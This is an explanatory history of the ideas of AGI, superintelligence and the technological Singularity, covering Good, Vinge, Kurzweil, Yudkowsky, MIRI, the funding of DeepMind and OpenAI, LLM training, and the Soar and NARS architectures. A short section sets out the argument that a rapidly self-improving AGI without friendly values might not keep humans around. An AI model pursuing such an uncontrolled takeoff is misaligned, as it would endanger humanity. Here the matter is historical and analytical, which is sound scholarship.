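# Competing research paths to artificial general intelligence and the role of the Singularity idea

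## What general intelligence, superintelligence and the Singularity mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that could do, or learn to do, about as wide a range of cognitive tasks as a human can. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), would far exceed human performance in nearly all domains. The technological Singularity is a hypothesised turning point at which machine intelligence drives change faster than humans can follow or predict.

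Researchers have tried to build machines with general intelligence since the 1950s but have never agreed on how. Some write out knowledge as symbols and rules, some try to copy the brain, and since the 2010s most of the money has gone into large neural networks. Some researchers see the Singularity as the reason to build AGI, others see it as a danger to prepare for, and many consider the idea a distraction.

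### Artificial general intelligence

The field of AI began with the aim of building thinking machines, but largely gave it up for a time. Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s, when early general-purpose projects had failed and mainstream researchers turned to special-purpose solutions for specific problems. The people who kept the original aim then needed a new name for their work, because "AI" had come to mean the special-purpose kind. Wang writes that many of them see AGI as simply the original AI with a "G" added.

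The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote it for a nanotechnology conference and warned that molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence would upset the balance between military powers. He used the phrase for machines at least as complex and as fast as a human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and replace a human mind in almost any phase of industry or war. He cared whether they could do jobs such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle, and did not require them to resemble a brain or be conscious.

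Nobody seems to have adopted the phrase. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* how it arose a second time. In about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. He knew their working title, "Real AI", would cause offence, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but preferred it to the alternatives. He learned of Gubrud's paper some years later.

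One alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. Goertzel thought its natural opposite, "weak AI", was a needlessly rude name for a system like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion. "Strong AI" also already had a meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the thesis (which he rejected) that a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists infer from IQ tests. Goertzel concedes that the word is an overstatement, since no real system will ever be totally general.

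Researchers who share the name still disagree about what would count. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, collects several definitions:

- OpenAI's charter of 2018 requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
- A Google DeepMind paper of 2023 replaces the single threshold with five levels, from "Emerging", which matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which outperforms every skilled person.
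- Some business definitions turn on money, such as $100 billion in profits or growth of 10% a year in world output.
- METR's own working definition is AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last for months.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg, sets a lower threshold of roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks. A system could meet that threshold and still fall far short of METR's, because the median person is not an expert at most things. The report adds that current models already surpass people in many respects but lack generality, so the first AGI by this standard would already be superhuman at many tasks.

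The word "general" has several meanings. Wang distinguishes the ability to solve every problem that humans can solve, which is what most users of large language models have in mind, from the ability to solve every problem that a computer could solve in principle. He prefers a third definition, under which a general system should be able to *try* any problem that someone can represent to it, without necessarily solving it, and should get better with experience. A claim that AGI has arrived, or will arrive in a given year, therefore means little until the speaker says which definition applies. Wang treats all such claims as personal opinions.

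### Superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues do not count AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superintelligence because each excels in only one domain. It is harder to settle which humans a superintelligence must outperform. The 2023 DeepMind levels use skilled individuals as the comparison. Genewein and colleagues use large groups of experts, partly because one AI system may run as millions of copies at once and they did not want the definition to depend on whether those copies count as one mind or many.

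"Better than humans" is still not a fixed standard, because people become more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, humans could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. To fix the standard, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI has to beat such groups reliably, and do the work perhaps ten times faster.

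The size of the step from AGI to ASI is an open question. Gubrud thought a machine that reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, because a computer does not tire, has direct access to databases and fast arithmetic, sends signals about a million times faster than neurons do, and can be copied without twenty years of schooling. Genewein and colleagues list similar advantages and think AI is unlikely to level off near human ability. They add that physics and the theory of computation would limit an ASI too, and that nothing guarantees it could cure ageing or restore the climate.

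### Where the Singularity idea came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, for instance by becoming infinite. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the word to human history in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of modern computing. Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's paraphrase, and he gives no date and does not mention machine intelligence. Just before this, he quotes von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose its curiosity about science, so the conversation was probably about civilisation at large.

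In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He claimed that human survival depends on building one early. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intellect far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

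Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and most of his paper is about how to do it. He believed the design would require a better understanding of the brain or of human thought, so he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning. The explosion argument has remained influential for much longer than that theory. The argument is weakest where it infers an explosion from a machine's ability to design a better machine, because an explosion also requires each round of improvement to be large enough to drive the next.

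Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the word to the machine. In a 1983 opinion piece for *Omni* magazine he argued that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Ten years later he developed the thought for a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, names four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

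- a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network that wakes up together with its users;
- a link between computer and user so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

He expected the event between 2005 and 2030, and based this estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which the first three routes depend on. He expected a break with the past because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. He argued that minds able to run such experiments faster still would be to humans what humans are to animals.

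Vinge said that superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He read von Neumann as thinking only of ordinary progress. Vinge also doubted that speed alone would produce the most important changes. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind running very fast and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs in kind. As an example, he thought it doubtful that a dog's mind run at enormous speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of its own time.

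Kurzweil brought the idea to general readers in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He bases his argument on what he calls the law of accelerating returns: progress compounds because each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next. When one technology reaches its limits, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Kurzweil thinks people misjudge the future because they expect the coming decades to bring about as much change as the last ones did. An entry on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about advanced AI write, illustrates the claim that progress accelerates by noting that the last 200 years held more technological revolutions than the 20,000 before them. Kurzweil extrapolated from past trends to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045.

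### Three meanings of one word

By the mid-2000s, people were using "the Singularity" for several different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had founded to work on the risks of advanced AI. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong one.

*Accelerating change* is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. In the strong version, technological change follows curves so smooth that forecasters can predict fairly precisely when future inventions, including AI, will arrive.

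Vinge's *event horizon* is the idea that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and that the resulting future will differ in kind from anything new gadgets could produce. In the strong version, nobody can predict that future at all. Predicting Deep Blue's moves would require playing chess at its level, and predicting a superhuman mind's decisions would likewise require matching its intelligence.

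The idea of an *intelligence explosion* comes from I. J. Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises to superintelligence before reaching physical limits.

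The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to the year 2099. Suppose that smarter-than-human AI arrives before then. If the explosion school is right, the forecast is far too low, because engineering would then proceed at the speed of transistors rather than human neurons. If the event-horizon school is right, any such forecast is hopeless, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a mind better than his own. The two schools also conflict in a way that Yudkowsky does not spell out. The claim that a superintelligence will keep improving itself until it reaches physical limits is a prediction of its behavior, and a strict believer in the event horizon holds that no one can make such predictions.

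This division into three schools is useful, but the texts don't fit it neatly. In his 1993 paper, Vinge relies on a smooth curve of hardware progress for his date, describes a runaway process like Good's, and says the outcome is unknowable, so all three schools can claim him. The word "Singularity" has also mostly lost its mathematical sense. As Genewein and colleagues note, ordinary exponential growth never becomes infinite at a finite date, yet people use the word for any rapid take-off of AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a June 2025 essay called "The Gentle Singularity" that humanity was past the event horizon and that the take-off had started. He was using the vocabulary of two schools to describe fairly smooth change, which is the third school's view.

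### How neural networks and language models work

Most of the leading AI systems today are neural networks. A neural network is a very large mathematical function built from simple units in layers. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and outputs other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its *weights*, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the sum before passing it on. A common rule turns negative values into zero. The weights, together with a few similar adjustable numbers, are the network's *parameters*. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, none of them set by hand.

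Training is the search for weights that give good outputs. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are noise. The training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, and expresses the error as a single number, the *loss*. It then works backwards through the layers, a procedure with the name *backpropagation*, to find how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight went up a little. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

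new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

For example, if the slope is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1, the weight drops by 0.02. A single step hardly changes anything, but after a great many steps and examples, the network usually gives sensible outputs for inputs that were not in its training data. This ability to generalise makes the method worth the expense.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. Developers split text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. For example, if the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 after "The capital of France is", the loss is about 1.61. Once training has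 raised that probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. The correct next token is already in the text, so nobody has to label the data, and developers can train on a large share of what people have put on the internet. To produce text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the passage, and repeats.

This stage, called *pretraining*, produces a model that continues documents. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on sample conversations, on human judgements of which answers are better, and on tasks such as mathematics and programming where software can check the result. The last two usually involve reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Many recent models also write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems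 when they can use more computation for this reasoning.

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. The model can use the text it is given, but by default it retains nothing from one conversation to the next. METR attributes the substantial improvement of LLMs in recent years to better algorithms and to *scaling*, which means training with more computation, data and parameters. Some researchers believe a few more years of scaling will be enough to reach AGI, while others believe AGI will require fundamentally new approaches.

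### The research paths

Part of that disagreement is about the goal. Wang observes that every AGI project is inspired by human intelligence but abstracts something different from it. A project may try to reproduce the structure of the brain, human behavior, the ability to solve practical problems, the set of human mental functions, or some general principle of rational action. The best approach to one of these goals is usually a poor approach to the others. In practice the research paths overlap, and developers of language models in particular borrow freely from reinforcement learning.

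| Path | Central bet | A leading advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architectures | A mind needs an overall design, with specified memories, representations and control processes | John Laird, co-creator of the Soar architecture |
| Neurosymbolic AI | Neural networks need explicit symbols, rules or programs alongside them to reason reliably | Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist |
| Universal AI | A mathematical theory of the optimal agent can guide the design of real ones | Marcus Hutter, originator of the theory's ideal agent, AIXI |
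| Whole brain emulation | A sufficiently detailed computer model of a scanned brain will reproduce its behaviour | Randal Koene, neuroscientist |
| Scaled language models | More computation, data and parameters will take current methods most of the way | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic |
| Reinforcement learning | An agent that learns from its own experience can go beyond what human text contains | Richard Sutton, computer scientist |
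| World models | Intelligence requires a learned model that predicts how the world responds to actions | Yann LeCun, computer scientist |

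## How the Singularity idea organised transhumanists and AI researchers

In the 1990s, most people who took the Singularity seriously were transhumanists rather than AI researchers. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and bounded intelligence. They argued with one another on e-mail lists, and some of them later set up a research institute and a series of conferences, through which they met investors and the founders of DeepMind. A separate circle of researchers formed around the term AGI in the same years, and several people belonged to both groups.

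### The Extropians

The philosopher Max More launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. He used "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy, for the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for growth. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians. The Observer (1995) reported that More, while a student at Oxford, became the first person in Europe to sign up with the American firm Alcor to have his body frozen after death.

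AI was one of the Extropy Institute's many interests. More (1997) told prospective members in *Extropy Institute information* that the institute wanted to extend life, augment intelligence, move off the planet and develop artificial intelligence. Its magazine also covered smart drugs, electronic money and how to abolish income tax. Even so, Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of the field of AI, gave the keynote speech at the institute's second conference in June 1995.

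The institute's most popular service was its e-mail list, which began in 1991. Members debated the Singularity there as well as cheering for it. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) collects posts from a two-week debate with Vernor Vinge, which began with whether humans could understand the minds that came after them. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then nineteen, both took part.

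### From discussion to activism

An Extropian named Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. Yudkowsky wanted the word for a movement. He says, in a recollection reproduced on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, that he asked Plus for ownership of the word, received it, and defined it to involve activism. In *The Singularitarian Principles* he called a Singularitarian "a friend of the Singularity". He was willing to include people who understood the Singularity as accelerating progress, although he used the term to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

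In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He listed three common complaints about the Extropians list: members rarely discussed what to do now, none of them had the resources to do it, and too many posts were poor. His own list would carry announcements, business proposals and requests for help, but not ethics, philosophy, or debate about whether a given future was desirable in principle.

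He said openly that the list's first priority was to attract internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers. He thought Singularitarians had plenty of brains but too little money, so he expected to relax the entry standards for any millionaire with a passing interest. The movement found wealthy backers within a decade, although his plan looks naive.

By March 2000 a successor list, SL4, was running. The name stands for "shock level 4", the top of a scale Yudkowsky devised to rate how strange a future a person can contemplate calmly. The conversation could be more down to earth. Greg A (2000), for example, in *Re: washington post article*, recommended an automated telephone assistant that he thought was as competent as a high-school intern.

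### The Singularity Institute changes its aim

Yudkowsky presented *The Plan to Singularity*, which set out his programme, as the first attempt to sketch a complete path to the Singularity. He wrote that he intended to spend his life making that future real. In July 2000 he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (EA Forum, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). Yudkowsky noted that much of the plan then became obsolete because the work now had an institution.

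At first Yudkowsky wanted to speed up the arrival of a superintelligence that he expected to be benevolent. Within about eight months he began to worry that high intelligence would not automatically make a machine kind. The Institute's early technical work deals with this problem. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) asks whether an artificial mind would act benevolently or harmfully, and describes the design features that he thought would make it "Friendly". He stressed that an AI's psychology could differ greatly from a human's, and that the designers' decisions would shape some of those differences.

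A design for a Friendly AI was still a design for an AI, and the sharper break came later. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls looking back in late 2002 at the AI proposals he had made in 1997. Alongside this he tells the story of another would-be AI builder who, on learning that he had overlooked safety, cried out that his carelessness had almost destroyed the world. In 1999 Yudkowsky had ruled out asking whether the future was desirable, but he now led a group that put the safety of its central project first.

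The Institute kept in touch with the mailing lists it had grown out of. In May 2004 it sent SL4 subscribers a newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), which thanked recent donors and, much as Vinge had, listed several technologies that might each lead to smarter-than-human intelligence.

### The Summits, LessWrong and a change of name

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford in 2006. Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky started it with PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, who also helped pay for it. The San Francisco Chronicle called the event a coming-out party for transhumanism in the Bay Area. The Institute held a Summit every year until 2012, with the later ones in San Francisco, San Jose or New York. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, the physicist Max Tegmark and the neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber appeared on the same programmes as Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns against ageing.

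Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong in 2009 for discussing errors in human reasoning. Many of its first members came from transhumanist circles, including the Extropians list and SL4. The Institute recruited staff and raised money there, but readers could also be critical of it. For a time, the most popular post in the forum's history was an assessment of the Institute by GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities.

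Meanwhile Kurzweil had co-founded Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley to prepare leaders for accelerating change. The university used "Singularity" for Kurzweil's broad wave of new technology, while the Singularity Institute used it for self-improving AI. According to *The Singularity Wars*, a LessWrong post about the confusion, Yudkowsky called the university's outlook "technoyay", and its graduates shortened its name, saying they had been "at Singularity".

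In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit and the "Singularity" brand from the Singularity Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, said in the university's announcement that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. He planned to use the money to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. The following month the Institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013).

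The sale completed the organisation's change of aim. As the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records, it cut back its public outreach from 2013 and moved into mathematical research on Friendly AI. It also drew closer to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker from that movement, had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum.

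### The AGI researchers

The researchers who gathered around the name "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) started instead from a wish to revive the original goal of AI, and they wanted colleagues to take them seriously. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, complain that work on general intelligence had acquired the same reputation as work on perpetual-motion machines. They answer that physics rules out perpetual motion, whereas nothing known to science rules out AGI.

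Their essay introduces the first AGI book, whose title Shane Legg had suggested. Wang says the book came out in 2006, though it is usually dated 2007. A workshop in 2006 attracted about 40 researchers. Mainstream AI researchers did not accept the organisers' view that intelligence should be studied as a whole, so the organisers then started their own annual conference in 2008 and journal in 2009, as well as a society.

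According to Wang and Goertzel in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later collection, a shared attitude united the field, namely that AI is a single problem which researchers can attack directly now. Researchers agreed on little else. Pennachin and Goertzel had written more bluntly that the first book's chapters contradicted one another so often that a good share of the contributors had to be significantly wrong.

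The Singularity circle and the AGI circle overlapped from early on. When Yudkowsky wrote the rules for his 1999 list, one of his sample topics was a comment on Webmind, the AI system that Goertzel's company was developing. He then contributed a chapter to the AGI book, alongside Pei Wang, Marcus Hutter, Schmidhuber and others. The editors describe it as a bold new theory of human intelligence from which he derived a design for AGI. Goertzel served for a time as the Singularity Institute's director of research. Legg, Goertzel's former employee, soon connected both groups to substantial funding.

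### Build it first or make it safe first?

Both circles believed that people could build AGI and that it would matter enormously, but they disagreed about the order of work. By 2008 Yudkowsky seemed to hold that researchers should find a robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AGI. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* summarised his position this way and called it a risky strategy. One risk is that someone less careful builds AGI first.

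Goertzel made the fullest reply from the other side. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* he says that he could not find a clear statement of the Institute's argument and so had to construct one himself. His reconstruction has two main steps:

- If someone builds an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design, it will probably improve itself to a superhuman level very fast (a "hard takeoff").
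- Most possible minds do not share the complex and fragile values of humans, so the resulting system would probably not keep humans happy, or keep them around at all.

Goertzel grants that the conclusion makes sense if the premises are true, but he does not accept them. The second premise, about the goals that machines would have, has long been disputed in its own right.

Wang agrees that crucial safety problems remain open but, contrary to the Institute, argues that researchers should speed up work on AGI to solve them rather than slow it down. He reports that most AGI researchers expect, on the evidence so far, that their work will benefit humanity, and he thinks some of the common fears come from misconceptions.

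There is a good case for this view, because it is hard to make a machine safe before anyone knows how it will work. Engineers usually learn about failures from early, weak versions, but this works only if those versions resemble the dangerous ones and leave enough time for corrections. If Goertzel's first step is right, there would be very little time, and a mistake in the first powerful system could be irreversible. So the disagreement about the order of work is largely about how fast a capable AI would improve, and neither side had direct evidence on that in 2010.

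### The links to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, spoke at that year's Singularity Summit about an approach to AGI based on how the brain works. DeepMind later recommended the talk to listeners of its podcast episode *Demis Hassabis - The interview*.

Hassabis told the New York Times, according to Business Insider, that he went to a party at Thiel's home planning to talk about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. He told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, two pieces of equal value. Thiel agreed to meet all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

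The Summit helped to introduce Hassabis, who was on the programme, to Thiel, who had co-founded the conference and helped to pay for it. Thiel also supported an institute devoted to superintelligence, so he was unlikely to dismiss a start-up that wanted to build AGI. People often say that the Summit got DeepMind its money, but Hassabis gives more credit to chess and to persistence, since he says he had been preparing for the meeting for a year.

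Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was another early investor in DeepMind, though he played a smaller part than some accounts suggest. According to a comment, evidently by Tallinn himself, on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, his fund stayed out of the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

OpenAI is connected to the Singularity idea mainly through Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which developed the intelligence-explosion argument at length and treated such an explosion as a danger. Bostrom, a philosopher, had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *The Singularity Prophets*, a hostile 2020 essay in Current Affairs, credits him with turning a subject for science fiction into a threat that academics and the public took seriously. Bostrom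 hedges throughout the book and warns in its preface that many of its points are probably wrong.

Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the topic in a February 2015 blog post. That December, they and several others founded OpenAI, with the stated purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Given this sequence, Bostrom probably influenced how they framed the project. They also wanted to get ahead of Google. In a May 2015 e-mail to Musk, later released in a lawsuit between them, Altman reasoned that nobody could stop AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The year before, Google had bought DeepMind, a laboratory that the Singularity circle had helped to fund.

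Bostrom's link to Anthropic is less direct. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021, with safety as its declared purpose, and Tallinn led its first investment round. By then, concern about superintelligence had spread through so many people, books and donors that it would be hard to isolate the effect of Bostrom's book. The choice between building advanced AI and studying its safety had divided Goertzel from the Singularity Institute, but OpenAI and Anthropic both set out to do the two at the same time.

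### What the idea supplied

The goal of building a machine with general intelligence did not depend on the Singularity idea, since it is as old as AI itself. Wang and Goertzel make their case for the field without relying on Vinge or Kurzweil. But the Singularity idea probably made this old ambition easier to admit to. Wang lists Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* among several books that were less technical but more influential than the researchers' own, and that appeared just as general-purpose AI was becoming less taboo. The idea mattered much more to Yudkowsky and the people he recruited, because it gave them both their goal and their reason for urgency.

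The money is easier to trace, but its importance is harder to judge. Thiel's $2.25 million was tiny compared with the billion dollars that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by 2020. But DeepMind received it when few investors wanted to hear about AGI, and Hassabis had spent a year preparing for his meeting with Thiel, so he probably had few other investors to approach. He might still have found another backer. Tallinn's 1% stake suggests that his support was useful to DeepMind but not decisive.

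The most lasting success of these circles was their vocabulary. Laboratories with no interest in transhumanism now use the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" in their plans. The word "Singularity" was less successful, because the institute that had done much to promote it sold the brand to people who used the word to mean something else.

Most of the technology came from outside the Singularity movement. In their survey of approaches to AGI in the 2000s, Pennachin and Goertzel noted that neural networks had inspired fewer direct attempts at it than symbolic methods had. They favoured their own design, which combined several methods, but acknowledged that AGI might arrive "by methods totally unrelated to those described here". From 2012 the rapid progress came from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of its pioneers, had worked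 on neural networks for decades without any help from the Singularity movement. In 2020 Current Affairs cited both as saying that superintelligence was of minimal concern, although Bengio has since become one of the best-known researchers to warn about it.

Schmidhuber is the main exception. He helped invent an important type of neural network in the 1990s, contributed to the first AGI book and spoke at the Summits. But his chapter in that book describes a method for searching through possible programs, which is not the line of work that led to today's language models.

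After deep learning succeeded, the public adopted the original AGI researchers' name for their goal but applied it to a technology that most of them had not worked on. Wang complains that many people now treat "AGI" and "LLM" as the same thing and have never heard of the alternatives.

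## Building a mind from symbols and specialised modules

The oldest alternative to the language model is to design a mind explicitly. Researchers who take this path disagree about how many methods a mind needs, and most now want the design to include neural networks.

### The case for symbols and separate faculties

A symbol, such as a word or the *x* in an equation, stands for something else. A program can combine symbols by rules without regard to what they stand for. One such rule is that if *x* is taller than *y* and *y* is taller than *z*, then *x* is taller than *z*. Anyone who knows this rule can immediately apply it to people, buildings or mountains they have never heard of.

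In the late 1990s Gary Marcus showed how a neural network without variables can fail to learn the rule that the output equals the input. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers but gave it only even ones, which end in 0. People who see a few of these examples infer the rule and copy 1111 as 1111. The network gave 1110, because the unit responsible for the last digit had only learned to output 0. Today's networks are vastly larger and generalise much better, but Marcus's point was that a rule with a variable is guaranteed to cover every case, whereas a network's coverage depends on its training.

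John Laird makes a more practical case for symbols in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022). He argues that symbols make reasoning more efficient and more general because they leave out the details of perception, and that an agent can inspect symbols and use them to communicate.

He also gives a good example of why a mind might need several faculties. You are asked to imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when you last saw that person's sister. This takes language, then mental imagery (the word becomes "MOM"), then general knowledge of who your mother's sister is, and finally a memory of a particular day. A Soar agent that does this task uses a different module for each step. Language, imagery, facts and experiences need different kinds of storage and search, so a designer has reason to build the modules separately and then work out how to connect them.

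### One decision in Soar

Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar in the early 1980s. It is a *cognitive architecture*, a fixed design for a whole mind to which programmers add knowledge for particular tasks. According to the Soar manual, the design is based on the hypothesis that all deliberate, goal-directed behaviour consists of choosing and applying *operators*, which are actions that change the current situation. Soar represents that situation in *working memory* and stores the agent's skills as if-then rules.

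The manual's standard example has three blocks, A, B and C, on a table. The goal is a tower with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. One decision cycle goes as follows:

1. **Input.** Data from the senses, and anything the agent has just recalled from long-term memory, enter working memory. They include the fact that each block is on the table.
2. **Elaboration.** Every rule whose conditions match fires, in parallel with the others. One rule infers that each block is clear, since nothing is on top of it. Other rules then propose operators. Any of the three blocks could go onto either of the other two, which makes six proposals. Further rules compare the proposals. Suppose that one of them prefers moving B onto C, because a tower has to start at the bottom. The phase ends when no more rules fire.
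3. **Selection.** A fixed procedure reads these preferences and picks a single operator, B onto C.
4. **Application.** The rules for that operator update working memory: B is now on C, and C is no longer clear. In a robot they would also write a command for the arm.
5. **Output.** Any commands go to the motors, and the cycle starts again.

Laird thinks an agent needs a cycle of about 50 milliseconds to act in real time, and says Soar achieves this with millions of items in long-term memory.

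The preference for B onto C is added here to the manual's program, which treats the six moves as equally good and lets Soar pick one at random. If the rules gave no basis at all for choosing, Soar would reach an *impasse* and open a *substate*, a separate workspace in which the same cycle runs to settle the choice. There the agent might imagine the result of each move or search its memory for a similar case. Impasses also arise when no rule proposes anything, and when the agent does not know how to carry out the operator it has chosen.

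Once the substate produces an answer, a process called *chunking* traces back through the reasoning to find which facts the answer depended on. It stores those facts as the conditions of a new rule, with the answer as its action. The next time the situation comes up, the rule fires immediately, without deliberation. Chunking can learn a rule from a single experience, and it is an attractive account of how practice turns slow deliberation into habit.

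Laird rates Soar on fifteen capabilities that he considers important for human-like agents. He gives it eight passes, five partial passes and two failures, for lacking a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. Soar has controlled more than twenty real robots, and some agents have run without interruption for thirty days. Yet after forty years, he feels that essential elements are still missing. One reason he gives is that researchers show a capability on a few tasks and then assume it will hold across all of them. Rosie, a Soar agent that learns new tasks from conversation with an instructor, still cannot handle unrestricted language and relies on a good deal of knowledge that its programmers put in.

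### NARS: one logic for a system that never knows enough

Soar has acquired more mechanisms over the years, whereas Pei Wang hopes to produce reasoning, learning and planning from a single logic in NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. Wang designs NARS to work with insufficient knowledge and resources, meaning that it may lack relevant facts or the time to consider those it has. No belief can therefore serve as an axiom, a truth fixed for good.

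In Wang's logic every belief carries two numbers. *Frequency* is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and *confidence* grows with the amount of evidence:

frequency = *w*⁺ / *w*  confidence = *w* / (*w* + *k*)

Here *w* is the total amount of evidence, *w*⁺ is the supporting part, and *k* is a constant, usually 1. Suppose the system has observed four swans, three of them white. Its belief that swans are white has a frequency of 3/4 (0.75) and a confidence of 4/5 (0.8). If it then observes sixteen more swans, all white, the frequency rises to 19/20 (0.95) and the confidence to 20/21 (about 0.95). After a single observation of a white swan, the frequency would be 1 but the confidence only 0.5. Confidence never reaches 1, so a new observation can always change the belief.

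The system also uses these numbers in inference. Suppose it believes that the bird on the lake is a swan, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. It can then deduce that the bird is white. The conclusion's frequency is the product of the two premises' frequencies, 0.95, and its confidence is the product of both frequencies and both confidences, about 0.81. Longer chains of reasoning therefore automatically produce conclusions with lower confidence, as they should.

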